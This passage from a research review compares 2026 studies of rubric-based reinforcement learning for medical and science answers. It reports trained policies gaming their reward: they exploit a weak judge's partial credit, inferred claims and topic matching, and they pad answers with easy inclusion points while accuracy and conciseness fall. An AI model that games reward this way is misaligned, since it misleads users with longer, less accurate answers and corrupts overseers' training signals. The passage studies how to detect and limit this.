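The theory implies that a rubric must separate excellent answers from very good ones. A rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone usually can't. One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc, which point to a dangerous clot behind the eye. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro named the clot, and each scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then compared the answers and added a criterion to the rubric that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis. The one answer that had mentioned this scored 25 out of 27 on the revised rubric, and the other scored 22.

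The full method scores a pool of answers with the current rubric, asks GPT-4.1 for criteria that distinguish the two highest-scoring answers, and then repeats the process. The table gives the health results and each kind of rubric's accuracy in predicting which of two answers GPT-4.1 would prefer, counting ties as errors.

| Reward | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Accuracy on stronger answers | Accuracy on weaker answers |
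|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 26.8% | 0.304 | not reported | not reported |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
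| Refined with four pairs from 16 leading models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Accuracy improved more for strong answers, where it matters most according to the theory. But even the best rubrics predicted GPT-4.1's choice between strong answers less than half the time.

In longer runs, policies trained on prompt-only rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early, and their win rates and benchmark scores then dropped quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs kept their scores up for much longer, but they also declined late in training.

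The conclusion therefore applies only to rubrics refined with several pairs of answers, and these delay the problem rather than prevent it. The long runs compared better rubrics with worse ones and didn't include a judge that gave overall scores, so they don't show that rubrics hold up longer than ordinary AI feedback. In the shorter runs, the prompt-only rubric did worse than the learned reward model on win rate and about the same on HealthBench. Only the rubrics refined with four pairs beat both of them on both measures. Their extra criteria drew on the answers of up to 16 leading models, so the protection may come largely from those models' knowledge.

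### Failures of the judge and gaps in the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study from Scale AI, distinguishes two ways a rubric reward can go wrong. The judge can credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it can correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. The model-written rubrics came from a public collection. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B. As a proxy for true quality, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as the reward. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in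 science.

To measure the judge's failures, the team looked at each criterion that the training judge had started to credit in the last 25 steps:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge starts crediting ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. This estimate is cautious because all three must agree.

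| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science | HealthBench score of the medical policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% | 0.293 at step 200, 0.277 at step 450 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no trend | 19% to 28%, no trend | 0.303 at step 200, 0.316 at step 450 |

After step 200, the policy trained with the weaker judge lost about a fifth of its HealthBench gain over the untrained model, which scored 0.214, even though its training reward kept rising. Exploitation grew in the same way in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem is not specific to small policies.

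Scored against experts' labels on a fixed set of medical answers, GPT-4o-mini got 76 out of 100 and GPT-OSS-120B got 80. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge got worse, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B did not. The panel members scored between 80 and 81, so by this test they were hardly better judges than GPT-OSS-120B.

The team classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and found three common mistakes. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In the sodium bicarbonate example, the judge might credit an answer that recommends 150 mEq but doesn't say over how many hours. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, and in 29% it matched the general topic instead of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions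 for both, which fits the wider evidence that judges share many of their errors.

This part of the study favors the skeptic, because both judges used the same rubrics and whether the policy kept improving depended on the judge. The study also helps defenders of rubrics, since rubrics can reveal which criteria the policy is exploiting, which an overall score can't show. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a similar quantity, the share of criteria that the training judge counts as met and a stronger judge rejects. Its method randomly leaves out some criteria during training so that the policy can't keep optimizing against the same list.

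A written rubric also allows a warning signal that needs no outside judge. The Scale AI team had the current policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were for the same policy without the rubric. A small difference means that the policy already writes much as it does when given the rubric. The signal's correlations with the panel's scores were between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of theirs. The weaker judge's reward gave no warning because it kept rising almost to the end.

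Training with GPT-OSS-120B did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. A panel of three models compared the resulting medical policy's answers with the original model's. When judging by the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale show that the trained policy improved in some respects and got worse in others.

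| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is the balance of criteria in the rubrics. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers almost tripled in length and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and the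 study did not retrain the policy with better-balanced rubrics.

The panel's judgments without the rubric have their own bias. The judges had instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long answer with several mistakes below a short accurate one. These instructions amount to a general rubric, and they penalize what the training had encouraged. On HealthBench prompts, where the physicians' rubrics give more weight to penalties, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

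*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the damage to a third cause, how explicit aggregation adds up the verdicts. After 300 steps of GRPO on medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's own criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for this case.

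A weighted sum lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easier points, as answer C did in the sodium bicarbonate example. The study measured this incentive by editing the model's answers before training. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

The researchers kept the criteria word for word and changed only the scoring. Giving credit for a group of related criteria only if the answer met all of them recovered a third of the score lost on the physicians' criteria. Implicit aggregation recovered nearly 40%. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. The study's own method, which groups the criteria and adds a condition to each group that can cancel its credit, reached 36.8, well above ordinary rubric training but far below the untrained model. These results are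 evidence against the idea that judging each criterion separately makes the reward safer, though other ways of combining separate judgments might do better.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Who wrote the rubrics | Training judge | Steps and learning rate | Final scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, from the instruction and general rules | Qwen3-14B, trained on the gold judge's scores | 1,200 at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | GPT-OSS-120B |
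| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1, from the prompt and then from excellent answers | GPT-4.1-mini | 320 in finance, longer in the extended runs, at 10 × 10⁻⁶ | GPT-4.1, plus tests with expert criteria |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Models, in a public collection | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | about 475 at 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | Three leading models, with and without the rubric, plus HealthBench |
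| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Models, in public collections | Doubao-mini | 300 at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using physicians' criteria |

The first two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, rubrics failed when models wrote them without seeing any answers. Zhang and colleagues then refined their rubrics using excellent answers from other models, which postponed the failure compared with the original rubrics. Liu and colleagues tested only basic rubrics against no rubric, and found that basic rubrics don't prevent the failure. Models wrote the rubrics used in training in all four studies, so none shows whether experts' criteria would last longer.

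The strength of the judge explains part of the rest. The Scale AI study varied only the judge, and the stronger one stopped the exploitation rate from growing. Liu and colleagues' judge had close to 90 points of agreement with the gold judge, but it was trained on a fixed set of other models' answers, so it was probably less reliable on the unfamiliar answers that the policies produced after hundreds of steps.

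Step count is a poor measure of training length because the learning rate sets the size of each update. *Chasing the Tail* used a nominal learning rate ten times that of the 1,200-step runs, so its shorter runs may have moved the policy as far. In the Scale AI study, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200. Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge with a similar policy and stopped at step 300, possibly after their policies had peaked.

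The choice of final scorer may matter most. In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. Zhang and colleagues did this deliberately, so that differences between two models' preferences would not confound the comparison, but the win rate therefore measures how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences. In the Scale AI study, the same panel of three models could have produced a clear success or a clear failure, depending on whether it was given the rubric. Experts checked the panel's grading on answers from GPT-4 models, not on the long answers that the trained policies wrote.

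In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a rubric judge so they can see when a policy starts to exploit one.

Judges without a rubric can also contradict each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two such judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the rubric-trained policy in writing, but in science DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in about 90%. The study also used two tests with known answers. Rubric training raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's score on GPQA-Diamond from 41.1% to 44.7% and lowered its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2% to 62.6%. The 8-billion-parameter policy gained 6.9 points on GPQA-Diamond, and its MedQA score hardly changed.
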